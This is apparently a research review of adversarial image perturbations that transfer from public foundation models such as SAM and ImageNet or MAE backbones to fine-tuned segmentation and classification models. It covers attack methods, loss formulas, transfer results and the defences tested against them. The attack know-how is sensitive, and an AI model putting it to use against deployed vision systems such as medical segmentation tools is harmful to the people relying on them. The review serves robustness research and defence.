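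The UCD experiments include a version of Xia and colleagues' attack, recomputed on SAM 3 as a universal pattern. It reduced average precision to 21.76, only about three points above UCD's result. Removing the term that changes the image features from UCD's loss weakened UCD more than removing any other part. SAM 3's image encoder is therefore still a good target, although an attacker can also target the model's presence score.

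The UCD and AdvPCS papers disagree sharply about how well older attacks work on SAM 3. When UAP-SAM2 was recomputed on SAM 3, it left an average precision of 56.82 in the UCD experiments, which is almost no damage, but an average mIoU of 11.58% on still images in the AdvPCS experiments. The UCD experiments updated each pattern 200 times, while the AdvPCS experiments used 1,500 frames and 15 passes, or about 22,500 updates, and a larger budget. Budget alone can have a large effect. UCD itself left a precision of 56.73 with a budget of 4 and 5.81 with a budget of 16. An attack reported to fail on a newer model may therefore only have had too few updates or too small a budget.

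### From SAM 3 to SAM 3.1, and from images to video

The table shows what the UCD pattern computed on SAM 3 did to SAM 3.1.

| Dataset | SAM 3.1 mask precision, no attack | With the pattern from SAM 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SACo-Gold | 59.87 | 14.43 |
| LVIS | 51.05 | 22.17 |
| RefCOCO | 32.94 | 11.24 |
| PhraseCut | 26.07 | 7.37 |
| OpenImages | 58.81 | 13.10 |
| Average | 45.75 | 13.66 |

The pattern reduced average precision by 68% on SAM 3 and 70% on SAM 3.1, so it remained just as effective after the update. An attacker would not need to make a new pattern for Meta's new release. But this result suggests that the two models respond very similarly to image changes, and the experiments don't measure how much the encoder changed between releases.

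In the AdvPCS experiments, patterns computed on one of SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3 also degraded the other two. EfficientSAM3 is a smaller model that learns from several versions of SAM.

In video, SAM 3's memory carries some of the damage from altered frames to later, unaltered ones. In the UCD experiments, this damage grew as the researchers altered more of each 15-frame clip. The loss of precision rose from 4.00 points with one altered frame to 5.31 with seven. Altering 14 frames lowered precision on the last frame from 53.94 to 43.58, so SAM 3 still kept about four-fifths of its precision. An attacker who wants a video model to fail throughout would do better to alter every frame, as AdvPCS did when it reduced average mIoU on video from 77.74% to 18.33%.

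### Models fine-tuned from SAM 2 or SAM 3

None of these experiments tested the attack on a model fine-tuned from SAM 2 or SAM 3 for a specialised task. Zhou and colleagues attacked official SAM 2 models and SAM2Long, which changes how SAM 2 uses its memory in long videos but requires no further training. The SAM 3 experiments also targeted general-purpose models.

The closest case is a defence test in the UCD paper, which froze SAM 3's image and text encoders and retrained the parts that find objects and judge whether they are present. The training data included images carrying the UCD pattern, so the model could learn to resist it. The original pattern still lowered the model's precision from 60.62 on clean images to 20.84, almost the same as before the retraining. Replacing or retraining the later parts of a model may therefore offer little protection if the encoder stays as released.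 However, the test kept the original task and did not include a fine-tuned encoder.

SAM 2's weights are also public, so an attacker targeting a model fine-tuned from SAM 2 could compute the perturbation on SAM 2 itself instead of relying on transfer from the original SAM. SAM2-Adapter would be a natural model to test this on, because it handles shadow and camouflaged object segmentation, the tasks on which Xia and colleagues attacked the earlier models.

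## How does this differ from attacks through ImageNet-pretrained backbones?

Before SAM existed, researchers were already attacking fine-tuned models through their public parents. By 2018 they had done this to image classifiers, mostly through parents trained on ImageNet, and similar attacks have since worked on models built from video encoders and image-text encoders. SAM may make such attacks easier in some ways, because it is the parent of many segmentation models and is easy to identify as the parent, but nobody has measured either effect. The older experiments also test how much protection a developer gets from fine-tuning the whole encoder, which the SAM experiments leave open.

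### Copying the features of another image

In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Wang, Yao and colleagues attacked "student" classifiers. Developers make a student by copying a public "teacher" network, replacing its last layer and training some or all of the layers on a new task. The attacker has the teacher's weights and knows which layers were left unchanged in the student, but does not have the student's weights or training data.

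The attacker takes a source image $x_s$ and a target image $x_t$ from the class that the student should wrongly report, and solves

$$\min_{x'_s} \; \lVert T_K(x'_s) - T_K(x_t) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x'_s, x_s) < P$$

$T_K$ is the output of the teacher's first $K$ layers, $d$ measures how distorted the altered image looks to a person, and $P$ is the limit on that distortion. If the student kept those $K$ layers and the match were perfect, it would give both images the same label, whatever its later layers had learned. Zheng, Zhang and Hao used the same reasoning five years later when they pulled one image's SAM embedding towards another's. An attacker who would accept any wrong label tries five target images and keeps the one whose features are easiest to copy.

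| Student's task | Teacher's training data | Layers trained for the task | Chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Other faces | Last one | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | ImageNet | Last one | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | ImageNet | Last 6 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | ImageNet | All 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack works very well when developers retrain only the last layer and poorly when they fine-tune every layer. The table alone is weak support for this, because the four student models also differ in task, network and distortion budget. The budget for traffic signs was more than three times the budget for flowers. Almost any perturbation made the iris model fail, so the attack's 100% success rate on it is little evidence that the method works.

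A test within the traffic-sign model is more convincing. The attack worked best when it copied features at layer 10, the last layer the student had kept, and less well when it targeted earlier or later layers.

Wang and colleagues also tried an ordinary attack on the teacher's own class predictions, but fewer than 0.3% of the resulting images fooled any student. Attack-SAM was likewise the weakest attack on models fine-tuned from SAM, although it did far more damage to them than the ordinary attack did to the students.

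### Finding out which parent a model has

The 2018 work also includes a way to identify the teacher by querying the student. When developers have retrained only the last layer, the student's output before its final normalisation is

$$S(x) = W \, T(x) + B$$

where $T(x)$ is the teacher's final feature vector and $W$ and $B$ are the weights and constants of the new layer. The attacker makes a fingerprint image for each candidate teacher, altered until that teacher's features are all close to zero. If the guess is right, only $B$ remains, and its entries turn out to be nearly equal. If the guess is wrong, the features are not zero and the output is much more uneven.

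Wang and colleagues measured the unevenness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (all equal) to 1. They tested seven students with seven different teachers, using ten fingerprint images per candidate. The coefficient was always below 0.06 for the right teacher and above 0.44 for every wrong one. The method could also distinguish two releases of Google's InceptionV3 network that differed only in their weights.

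The method did not work on the traffic-sign and flower models, where the coefficient stayed above 0.839. This only partly limits the attacker, because the models the method can identify are the ones most vulnerable to the attack.

### Attacks without an image from the victim's task

An attacker needs an image from a target class to imitate it, but someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock may have no photograph of anyone the lock accepts. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, assume that the attacker knows only the pre-trained model from which the target model was fine-tuned.

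Their method exploits the simple last layer that developers usually add. In a face network called VGG-Face, this layer receives 4,096 feature values and computes a weighted sum of them for each person. The attacker starts from a blank image and alters it until one of the values is very large and the others are zero or below. Suppose the new layer gives that value a weight of 0.3 for one person and 0.1 for another. At a value of 10, the two scores are 3 and 1, and the model assigns the first person a probability of 88%. At a value of 100, the scores are 30 and 10, and the probability is almost 100%.

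The attacker doesn't know the weights, so they submit images made to produce different feature values until the system accepts one. Rezaei and Liu report that a few attempts are enough to make the model recognize some identity. The same images can be reused against every model fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. They may not look like faces, so the attack suits systems that no person monitors. It also needs a frozen feature extractor followed by a plain weighted sum, which is not how models built from SAM produce masks.

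Other researchers soon described the problem in general terms. The survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) names the public availability of teacher models as the main vulnerability of this way of building models. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) proposes that each output of a fine-tuned classifier is roughly a weighted sum of its parent's outputs, so whatever disturbs the parent should also disturb the classifier. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes attacks that use only the feature extractor and need no information about the victim's labels. These attacks lowered the accuracy of a classifier for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, by over 40%.

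Ban and Dong's Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations (PAP, 2022) brought universal perturbations to these attacks. The attacker has the parent model and its pre-training images but no information about the victim's task. They compute one pattern for all images that makes the features in the parent's early layers as large as possible.

In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that PAP's success depends heavily on how the parent was trained. They tested it using three parents with the same vision-transformer design. MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, DINO learns without labels to give different views of an image similar features, and AugReg learns from labelled images. PAP caused errors on about 95% of images when the victim was fine-tuned from MAE, but on only 23% to 57% when it was fine-tuned from DINO or AugReg.

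*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, an attack that also works without the pre-training images. The attacker uses the encoder and some unrelated images to train a small network that generates a single pattern for all images. The training pushes the altered images' features away from those of the clean images, changes fine texture and keeps the pattern faint. *DarkSAM* later used a similar loss term for texture against SAM.

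Zhou and colleagues tested AdvEncoder on encoders from fourteen self-supervised training methods. On encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, a faint pattern with a perturbation budget of 10 had an average success rate between 67% and 83%, depending on the training method. A visible patch covering 3% of the image reached 91% to 95%. On the six encoders used to compare AdvEncoder with PAP, the faint pattern beat every version of PAP, though by only about two percentage points on one encoder.

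### The Downstream Transfer Attack

In the Downstream Transfer Attack (DTA) by Zheng, Ma and colleagues, the attacker has access to the image, as in the attacks through SAM by Xia and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues. DTA fits a perturbation to each image using only the public pretrained model. The attacker doesn't know how the developers fine-tuned the victim model or what data they used.

A vision transformer represents an image as a list of feature vectors called tokens, most of which correspond to patches. DTA tries to make every token point in a new direction. At layer $k$ it lowers the average cosine similarity between clean and altered tokens:

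$$L^k = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \cos\big( f^k(x)_t, \; f^k(x')_t \big)$$

Here $f^k(x)_t$ is token $t$ of the clean image and $f^k(x')_t$ is the same token of the altered image. If one token's direction changes by 90 degrees and another's doesn't change, their similarities are 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. Averaging gives each token the same influence, whereas tokens with large values would dominate if the attack joined all the tokens into one long vector.

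The lower this average fell on the parent model, the more often the altered images fooled the fine-tuned model. An attacker can therefore use the average to judge an attack without access to the fine-tuned model, and to help choose which layers to attack. The weakest layers were 1 to 3 in the MAE encoder, 7 to 9 in DINO, and 11 and 12 in AugReg.

DTA first attacks layer 1 for three steps. If the average similarity falls below 0.25, it stops there. Otherwise, it simultaneously attacks every layer from a third of the way up through the top one for 20 steps. It then picks the four layers whose tokens changed direction most and restarts the attack on only those four.

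The attacks targeted 90 classifiers, one for each combination of three parent models, three fine-tuning methods and ten datasets. All used a ViT-B encoder pre-trained on ImageNet. The fine-tuning methods were full fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaptFormer, which adds adapters. The datasets included everyday objects, car models, bird species, aircraft, textures, food and house numbers. The table gives the average success rate over the ten datasets at a budget of 10.

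| Parent | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 96.44% | 95.78% | 95.15% |
| MAE | 94.77% | 95.57% | 94.90% |
| DINO | 88.13% | 94.32% | 95.90% |
| Average | 93.11% | 95.22% | 95.32% |

Zheng, Ma and colleagues define success as the share of all test images that the victim gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. The fully fine-tuned models misclassified about 14% of clean images on average, and the one built from MAE for aircraft misclassified 52%. On CIFAR10, which has ten equally common categories, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so a success rate of about 90% already means that the classifier has become useless.

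The attack still reduced average accuracy under full fine-tuning from about 86% to 7%. An older attack called NRDM, which pushes features away from their clean values at one fixed layer, had a success rate of 82.49% on the same models, compared with 50.72% for PAP.

DTA also worked on a segmentation model, lowering the mean intersection over union of UPerNet, fine-tuned from the MAE encoder to label everything in ADE20K scenes, from 48.13% to 15.54%. NRDM lowered it to 23.95% and PAP to 17.45%. PAP did nearly as much damage as DTA even though it uses a single pattern for all images, while DTA fits a perturbation to each one. This experiment is the closest older counterpart to the SAM experiments, because Meta also started SAM's encoder from MAE weights before training it on SA-1B.

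An object detector built from the same MAE encoder degraded less, with its mean average precision falling from 51.5% to 35.6%. However, the attack altered only a 448 × 448 region in the upper-left corner of each image, so objects elsewhere may have kept most of their detail.

### Does full fine-tuning protect a model?

Zheng, Ma and colleagues conclude that LoRA and AdaptFormer leave models more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does, because both methods keep the parent's weights fixed. Their tests vary the fine-tuning method while keeping the parent and dataset the same, so they are much better controlled than a comparison of SAMed with SAM-Road. But the average difference is only about two percentage points, and most of it comes from very few models.

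The overall gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA comes from the models fine-tuned from DINO. With AugReg as the parent, full fine-tuning left models slightly more exposed than the other two methods did. Even among the DINO models, those for two datasets produce almost nine-tenths of the overall gap. On house numbers, DTA's success rate was 37.09% after full fine-tuning and 78.00% after LoRA, and on CIFAR10 it was 74.82% and 90.31%. On the other eight datasets, DTA's average success rate against the DINO models was 96.2% after full fine-tuning and 96.9% after LoRA.

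AdaptFormer's higher average partly reflects its lower clean accuracy. Its models were wrong on about 16% of clean images, compared with 14% for the other two methods. DTA itself lowered accuracy by an average of 78.9 percentage points for full fine-tuning, 81.0 for LoRA and 79.2 for AdaptFormer.

DTA may be too strong to reveal much difference between fine-tuning methods, because most of the victims fail almost completely. Two weaker attacks succeeded less often after full fine-tuning. PAP's average success rate was 50.72% after full fine-tuning, 63.22% after LoRA and 66.50% after AdaptFormer, while NRDM's was 82.49%, 85.81% and 92.53%. Zheng, Ma and colleagues also tested models whose parent had learned to resist perturbations during pre-training. The success rate was almost 10 points higher after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, with similar accuracy on clean images. Full fine-tuning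 therefore seems to give some protection, but a strong attack can remove most of it.

Experiments on video models show a similar pattern. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attacks four systems that find when actions occur in a video, using only VideoMAE, the public model they are built on. Three of the systems use VideoMAE's features unchanged, and the fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tunes VideoMAE. The table gives mean average precision on one of the two datasets, at a budget of 8.

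| System | VideoMAE encoder | No attack | MI-FGSM | TVA with MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | Frozen | 50.40% | 6.73% | 0.12% |
| Tridet | Frozen | 49.85% | 6.77% | 0.44% |
| DyFaDet | Frozen | 49.85% | 7.02% | 0.29% |
| AdaTAD | Fine-tuned | 53.17% | 19.18% | 4.07% |

TVA, the paper's own attack, pushes each frame's features away from their clean values and makes neighbouring frames less alike. AdaTAD kept about 36% of its precision under MI-FGSM, compared with about 14% for the other systems. Under TVA, AdaTAD kept only 8%. The systems differ in more than fine-tuning, so some of AdaTAD's advantage may come from its design.

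Lu, Yu and colleagues use a formula of the same form as Xia and colleagues' Proposition 1 to explain why attacks transfer less well to fine-tuned encoders. But the attacks do not rank in the same order as they do with SAM. BSR was the strongest attack other than UMI-GRAT on CT scans, but it did almost no damage to the video systems.

The results for attacks that aim for a chosen wrong answer are harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues made their fully fine-tuned flower model report a chosen class only 1.1% of the time. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to alter any image so that a public encoder gives it the features of one chosen picture. Even after users fine-tuned the whole encoder, this attack produced the chosen class 84% to 100% of the time on average, depending on the encoder.

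Lei and colleagues say that their encoders' weights had nearly converged before fine-tuning and changed little during it. This is plausible because the encoders were small, had been trained on CIFAR10, and were fine-tuned on another set of everyday photographs in ten categories. The flower model had to learn 102 kinds of flower, and its developers found that training all 50 layers gave clearly better accuracy than training only the last. "Full fine-tuning" can therefore change an encoder a little or a lot, and the size of that change probably matters more for attack transfer than how many weights the developers allowed to change.

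Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied large models that answer questions about images. They report in *Simulated Ensemble Attack* that adversarial images made on the base model often fail once developers have fully fine-tuned it, which is another reason to be cautious about transfer.

### Shared weights or general similarity?

The main SAM papers don't show how much of the damage depends on shared weights. Tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, come closer to showing this.

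Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, designed an attack on vision transformers that is meant to push the final features away from their clean values and to change the attention matrix, which determines how much each patch draws on every other patch. The attack is meant to lower attention where the clean image produces high attention, so that the model attends to the wrong parts of the picture.

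When Silva and colleagues attacked CLIP itself, a perturbation budget of only 2 stopped the correct caption from ranking first for 99.14% of the images in Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. They then tested the perturbation computed on CLIP against three other image-text models, including a version of CLIP with a convolutional encoder, and its success rate on the same task was between 2.4% and 6.4%. Another attack, which was designed for better transfer and also uses the captions, reached at most 11.2%.

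That very large difference supports the view that sharing the exact encoder matters, but it may overstate how much this matters for SAM. The three other models differ from CLIP in their training or design, whereas the three sizes of SAM share both, and perturbations transfer between them fairly well.

Silva and colleagues also attacked segmentation models that add a simple output layer to DINOv2, a successor to DINO. On ADE20K, the ViT-B version's mean intersection over union fell from 45.0% to 0.9% at a budget of 8. Attacking the features alone reduced it to 4.4%, and attacking attention alone reduced it to 1.0%. For matching images with captions, attacking the features worked better than attacking attention. They think segmentation suffers more from an attack on attention because it depends on the spatial relations between patches. The main attacks on models fine-tuned from SAM target features,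 so attention may be an overlooked weakness in these models.

### What changes when the parent is SAM

Attacks on models fine-tuned from SAM closely follow the pattern of earlier attacks through ImageNet-pretrained backbones, but the parent model, the victim models and their outputs differ in ways that could matter. The experiments give some evidence about how much of the encoder the developers keep, how unusual the victim's images are, and what an attack can do to a mask. How easily an attacker can guess the parent and how many models share it are still matters of judgement.

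Models fine-tuned from SAM vary in how much of the encoder they keep unchanged, over much the same range as models fine-tuned from ImageNet classifiers. Grounded SAM keeps the whole encoder, while SAM-Road changes all of it. Among the ImageNet models, the face and iris models kept every layer but the last, and the flower model changed every layer. The published tests give no sign that developers generally keep more of SAM than of an ImageNet classifier.

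Developers who fine-tune SAM may have stronger reasons to freeze most of its layers than those who fine-tune ImageNet models, because SAM's largest encoder takes a lot of compute to retrain and medical datasets are often small. Wang and colleagues found that a shortage of data pushes developers towards training only the last layer, which leaves the model most exposed to attack. With 50 training images per person instead of 90, their face model was 97.69% accurate when they trained only the last layer and 19.1% accurate when they also trained the two layers before it.

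In both settings, an attack may transfer less well when the victim's images differ more from the parent's training images. SA-1B and ImageNet both consist mostly of ordinary photographs, so a CT scan is unusual for either parent. DTA had its lowest success rate on house numbers, which look little like most ImageNet pictures, and MI-FGSM moved the embeddings of medical and shadow models fine-tuned from SAM much less than SAM's own. But DTA still caused near-total failure on house numbers when the parent was AugReg, so unusual images alone don't protect a model. Nobody has measured this difference on a common scale for SAM and an older parent.

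Attacks can also seriously damage the masks of models that don't use SAM, as the results on UPerNet and DINOv2 show. Unlike a class label, a mask can be partly wrong. An attack might remove a tumour's edge, add a stray blob or erase an organ, and each error has different consequences for the user.

Forcing a specific error is probably harder for masks than for labels. If a classifier works from a single summary vector, an attacker can get a chosen class by moving that vector to the right side of a decision boundary. To get a chosen false outline, the attacker has to control features at many positions at once. Zheng, Zhang and Hao had some success at producing chosen masks on SAM itself, but nobody seems to have tried it on a model fine-tuned from SAM.

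An attacker can guess the parent of a promptable segmentation tool more easily than that of a general-purpose classifier, because the developer has fewer public models to choose from and SAM is an obvious first guess. The attacker still has to guess the version and size. The fingerprint method from 2018 would not help much, because it relies on a single weighted sum at the end of the network, and SAM's fine-tuned models end in a mask decoder or something similar. An attacker might instead submit images with perturbations computed on different candidates and see which does the most damage, but this would require queries and has not been tested on these models.

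A single adversarial pattern computed on SAM could in principle threaten every model built from it, and the same was true of the older ImageNet-pretrained backbones. Wang and colleagues note that Google's, Microsoft's and Facebook's tools all recommended building on a small set of public networks. SAM may be more dominant within segmentation than any single ImageNet classifier was within classification, but without a count of deployed models, that is only a reasonable guess.

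DTA's 93% success rate shouldn't be compared directly with the 77 Dice points that SAMed lost to UMI-GRAT. A success rate counts the images on which an attack succeeds, while a drop in Dice measures how much worse the masks became. Suppose an attack lowers the Dice score from 82 to 60 on every scan. Its success rate is 100% if any score below 70 counts as a failure, but 0% if the threshold is 50. DTA's figure also includes errors on clean images, which a drop in Dice excludes.

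Scores on the same scale are only a little easier to compare. At a perturbation budget of 10, DTA cut UPerNet's score by about two-thirds, and UMI-GRAT cut SAM-Road's recall by about the same proportion. But UPerNet labels scenes and SAM-Road traces roads, so the similar losses don't show whether a model inherits more or less weakness from SAM than from an ImageNet-pretrained backbone.

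## Which defences reduce the damage?

Nobody appears to have published a test of any defence against UMI-GRAT or VeSCA. Xia and colleagues list the lack of a validated solution among their paper's limitations, and Qin and colleagues call for more robust foundation models but do not test one. The available evidence on defences comes from SAM itself, image classifiers and a small ultrasound model.

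| Defence | Who can use it | Tested on | Did the attacker know of it? | Tested on a specialised model fine-tuned from SAM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a few values in SAM's encoder | Publisher | SAM | No | No |
| Releasing an adversarially trained parent | Publisher | Image classifiers | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on perturbed images | Developer | Image classifiers | No | No |
| Filtering or randomising images | Operator | An ultrasound model, classifiers, SAM and its successors | No | No |
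| Concealing the parent | Developer | Only indirectly | No | No |

The fourth column matters because an attacker who knows about a defence can account for it when computing the perturbation. A defence that stops only attacks that predate it may soon become ineffective.

### A more robust SAM

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, first designed an attack that works with both point and box prompts. They set each channel of SAM's embedding to zero in turn and measured how much the output changed. They then attacked the channels that ranked in the top five for both prompt types, pushing them towards the negative of their clean values.

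The attack counted as successful only if it reduced the overlap with the clean mask to below 50% for both point and box prompts. With a budget of 16, it succeeded on 75.6% of SA-1B images, compared with 44.5% for an attack designed for boxes and 3.3% for one designed for points. Its success rate on SAM 2 was 36.9%. A retrained decoder may rely on other channels, so this way of choosing targets could work less well on a fine-tuned model.

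Their defence changes only the convolutional layers at the end of the image encoder. Singular value decomposition splits a layer's weight matrix into three parts:

$$W = U P V^{\top}$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ hold fixed directions, and the diagonal matrix $P$ holds the singular values, which set how strongly the layer amplifies each direction. Long and colleagues retrain only $P$, a total of 512 numbers.

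For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. It triples an input along the direction (1, 1) and leaves an input along (1, −1) unchanged. Suppose a clean image produces the input (1, 1) and an attack adds (0.5, −0.5). The attack changes the output from (3, 3) to (3.5, 2.5). If retraining lowers the second singular value from 1 to 0.2, the clean output is still (3, 3), but the attacked output is now (3.1, 2.9), so the disturbance is four-fifths smaller.

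This can also remove useful information. A clean input of (2, 0) used to give (4, 2) and now gives (3.2, 2.8), which makes the two output values harder to tell apart. An attacker who knew about the change could also aim the disturbance along (1, 1), which the layer still triples.

Long and colleagues trained the 512 values on perturbed images from VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, using the correct masks as targets. The table gives mIoU in per cent before and after retraining.

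| Test | VOC | COCO | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, point prompts | 53.5 → 71.3 | 38.1 → 54.8 | 32.0 → 28.7 |
| No attack, box prompts | 87.1 → 80.9 | 78.8 → 64.2 | 94.0 → 74.0 |
| Attack designed for points | 29.5 → 50.8 | 26.9 → 47.1 | 23.7 → 52.2 |
| Attack designed for boxes | 16.9 → 39.5 | 11.7 → 37.2 | 17.2 → 41.5 |
| Cross-prompt attack | 6.4 → 35.0 | 5.9 → 29.6 | 8.1 → 36.0 |

The abstract reports an improvement of at least 15% under attack, but the published scores rise by 20 to 30 points in every test. The defence also lowers scores by 6 to 20 points on clean images with box prompts. That would be a serious drawback for a model like Grounded SAM, which uses boxes.

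After retraining, SAM scored higher with point prompts on clean VOC and COCO images, probably because VOC's masks cover whole objects and the training taught SAM to prefer whole objects when a click is ambiguous. This may also explain part of the gain under attack. The attack scores are also hard to compare with the clean ones. On SA-1B, the retrained model scores 52.2 under the point attack but only 28.7 with point prompts and no attack, so the two tests can't have used the same prompts and images.

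A bigger problem is that Long and colleagues don't describe any attack computed on the retrained model. If Meta released such a model, an attacker would use its public weights as the surrogate.

Retraining more of SAM did not help. When Long and colleagues used the same perturbed images to update the whole encoder and decoder, as MedSAM's developers did with medical images, the score for box prompts on clean SA-1B images fell to 8.6. (The similarly named *RobustMedSAM* (2026) addresses degraded medical images, not adversarial perturbations.)

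### Does robustness survive fine-tuning?

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, in which its developers attack it throughout training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. If Meta trained SAM's encoder this way, developers who fine-tune SAM would benefit only if the robustness survived fine-tuning.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tested this on classifiers in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*. They took a network adversarially trained on ImageNet, froze it, and trained a new last layer on clean CIFAR10 images. They then attacked the finished classifier with full knowledge of it, using its own gradients.

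| Parent | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack, budget 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| Adversarially trained | 88.33% | 22.66% |

The robust parent's accuracy under attack on ImageNet was about 27%, so most of its robustness carried over to the new task, though accuracy on clean images was two points lower. The fine-tuned model still got more than three-quarters of attacked images wrong.

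Shafahi and colleagues also divided a robust network into 17 blocks and retrained progressively more of them on clean images. The network stayed robust when they retrained only the last few blocks, but its robustness dropped suddenly when they retrained more. They could retrain the whole network and preserve its robustness by adding a technique from lifelong learning that helps a network retain what it learned earlier.

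If SAM's encoder were made robust to adversarial attacks, Grounded SAM would keep most of that resistance, but SAM-Road might lose it because it retrains every layer. SAMed and SAM-Adapter are harder to predict because they keep the original weights but add components that change the features.

Keeping the parent's weights also keeps the model similar to the attacker's surrogate. This may be why, when the parent was robust, the Downstream Transfer Attack worked better after LoRA than after full fine-tuning. Shafahi and colleagues gave the attacker the fine-tuned model itself, so their results don't reflect this disadvantage.

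A model fine-tuned from an ordinary parent like today's SAM inherits little robustness, and longer fine-tuning can reduce it. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked 231 vision transformers during fine-tuning. On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% after 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, even with an attack budget of only 1. Accuracy fell slightly more gradually with LoRA and adapters than with full fine-tuning.

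These attacks also used the fine-tuned model's own gradients. Stopping fine-tuning early might help against an attacker who has those gradients, but it would keep the encoder closer to the public model it started from, which could help someone attacking through SAM. Li and colleagues did not test attacks computed on the original model.

Robustness to ordinary image defects is a poor guide to robustness against transferred attacks. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) fine-tuned MedSAM and another medical version of SAM, then tested them with 19 disturbances, such as noise and motion blur, none of which was an attack. Intersection over union (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by an average of 0.025 with full fine-tuning and 0.048 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning was therefore more robust than LoRA, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found.

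### Training the fine-tuned model on perturbed images

Without a more robust SAM, a developer can use adversarial training during fine-tuning, but this is difficult when the pretrained model isn't robust. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that the resulting models often perform far worse than normally fine-tuned ones, even when the perturbations are small, and that some do little better than guessing. The networks start adapting to the new task only late in training. To address this, the paper proposes varying the perturbation budget during training.

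Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, designed a method called Gen-AF for the situation in which the attacker has the public parent. It works as follows:

1. The developer computes a perturbed copy of every training image, using the gradients of the model being fine-tuned.
2. The developer trains the model to classify the perturbed copies correctly. The classifier's learning rate is 0.005 and the encoder's is 0.0001, so that the encoder changes slowly and keeps what it learned in pre-training.
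3. During this training, a second loss term keeps the perturbed images arranged in relation to one another much as the clean images are.
4. The developer disturbs each layer's weights in turn and measures how much worse the model does on perturbed images. The 20% of layers that matter least are then trained on clean images to recover accuracy, while the rest stay fixed.

The loss term in step 3 is

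$$L_{gr} = \sum_{i,j} \left[ W^c_{ij} \log \frac{W^c_{ij}}{W^a_{ij}} + (1 - W^c_{ij}) \log \frac{1 - W^c_{ij}}{1 - W^a_{ij}} \right]$$

$W^c_{ij}$ is roughly the distance between the features of clean images $i$ and $j$, as a share of image $i$'s total distance to all the others. $W^a_{ij}$ is the same share for the perturbed copies. If both shares are 0.5, the pair adds nothing to the loss. If the share is 0.8 for the clean images and 0.5 for the perturbed ones, the pair adds 0.19.

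The small learning rate for the encoder is essential. In a test of the first stage, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowered clean accuracy from 77.84% to 24.51%.

Zhou, Li and colleagues tested the Gen-AF defence against five universal attacks, including PAP and AdvEncoder, with a perturbation budget of 10. Across ten encoders pre-trained on ImageNet and six classification tasks, the defended models correctly classified an average of about 81% of clean images, 73% of images perturbed by PAP and 71% of those perturbed by AdvEncoder. On one task, a model trained with TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, correctly classified 50.79% of clean images and 50.66% of those perturbed by AdvEncoder. With Gen-AF, these figures were 68.69% and 62.28%.

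Gen-AF's clean accuracy looks too high. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, yet ordinary fine-tuning averaged only about 72% on the same tasks, nine points below Gen-AF. The ordinary models were probably undertrained, so the comparison doesn't show that the defence preserves clean accuracy.

The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew that a developer had used Gen-AF could apply it to their own copy of the encoder with public data, then compute the perturbation on that copy. The tests also used universal perturbations, which are easier to defend against than the perturbations that UMI-GRAT and VeSCA fit to each image.

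All of the defended models were classifiers built on ResNet18, a small convolutional network. Adapting Gen-AF to SAM would require some redesign, because its third step compares one feature vector per image and SAM's embedding has 4,096. Computing perturbed copies of every image with a large encoder would also take a lot of computation. Training on perturbed images may still help outside Gen-AF, since training on those made by the Downstream Transfer Attack reportedly improves resistance to other transfer attacks too.

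Defences that need less computation did badly in the Gen-AF experiments. When only the last layer was adversarially trained, the PAP and AdvEncoder attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average. Pruning, which removes the least important weights, barely weakened the attacks until at least 60% of the weights were gone, and by then accuracy had fallen by nearly 30%. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* reports a similar failure on SAM 3, where pruning 60% of the weights reduced mIoU on clean images from about 70% to below 5% without improving it on attacked images.

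Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?*, are more hopeful about leaving the pre-trained model almost unchanged. They link a model's robustness on its final task to how little a perturbation changes the features the model receives. This fits the failure of last-layer training, because a new last layer doesn't make those features more stable.

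### Filtering and randomising the image

An operator, such as a hospital running a model it bought, may be unable to retrain the model but can filter images before the model receives them. If an attacker alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 10, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours reduces the size of each change to about 3.3. If the attacker instead raises a whole region by 10, the same filter removes almost none of the change. Filtering therefore works best on fine patterns, and an attacker who expects it can use broader ones.

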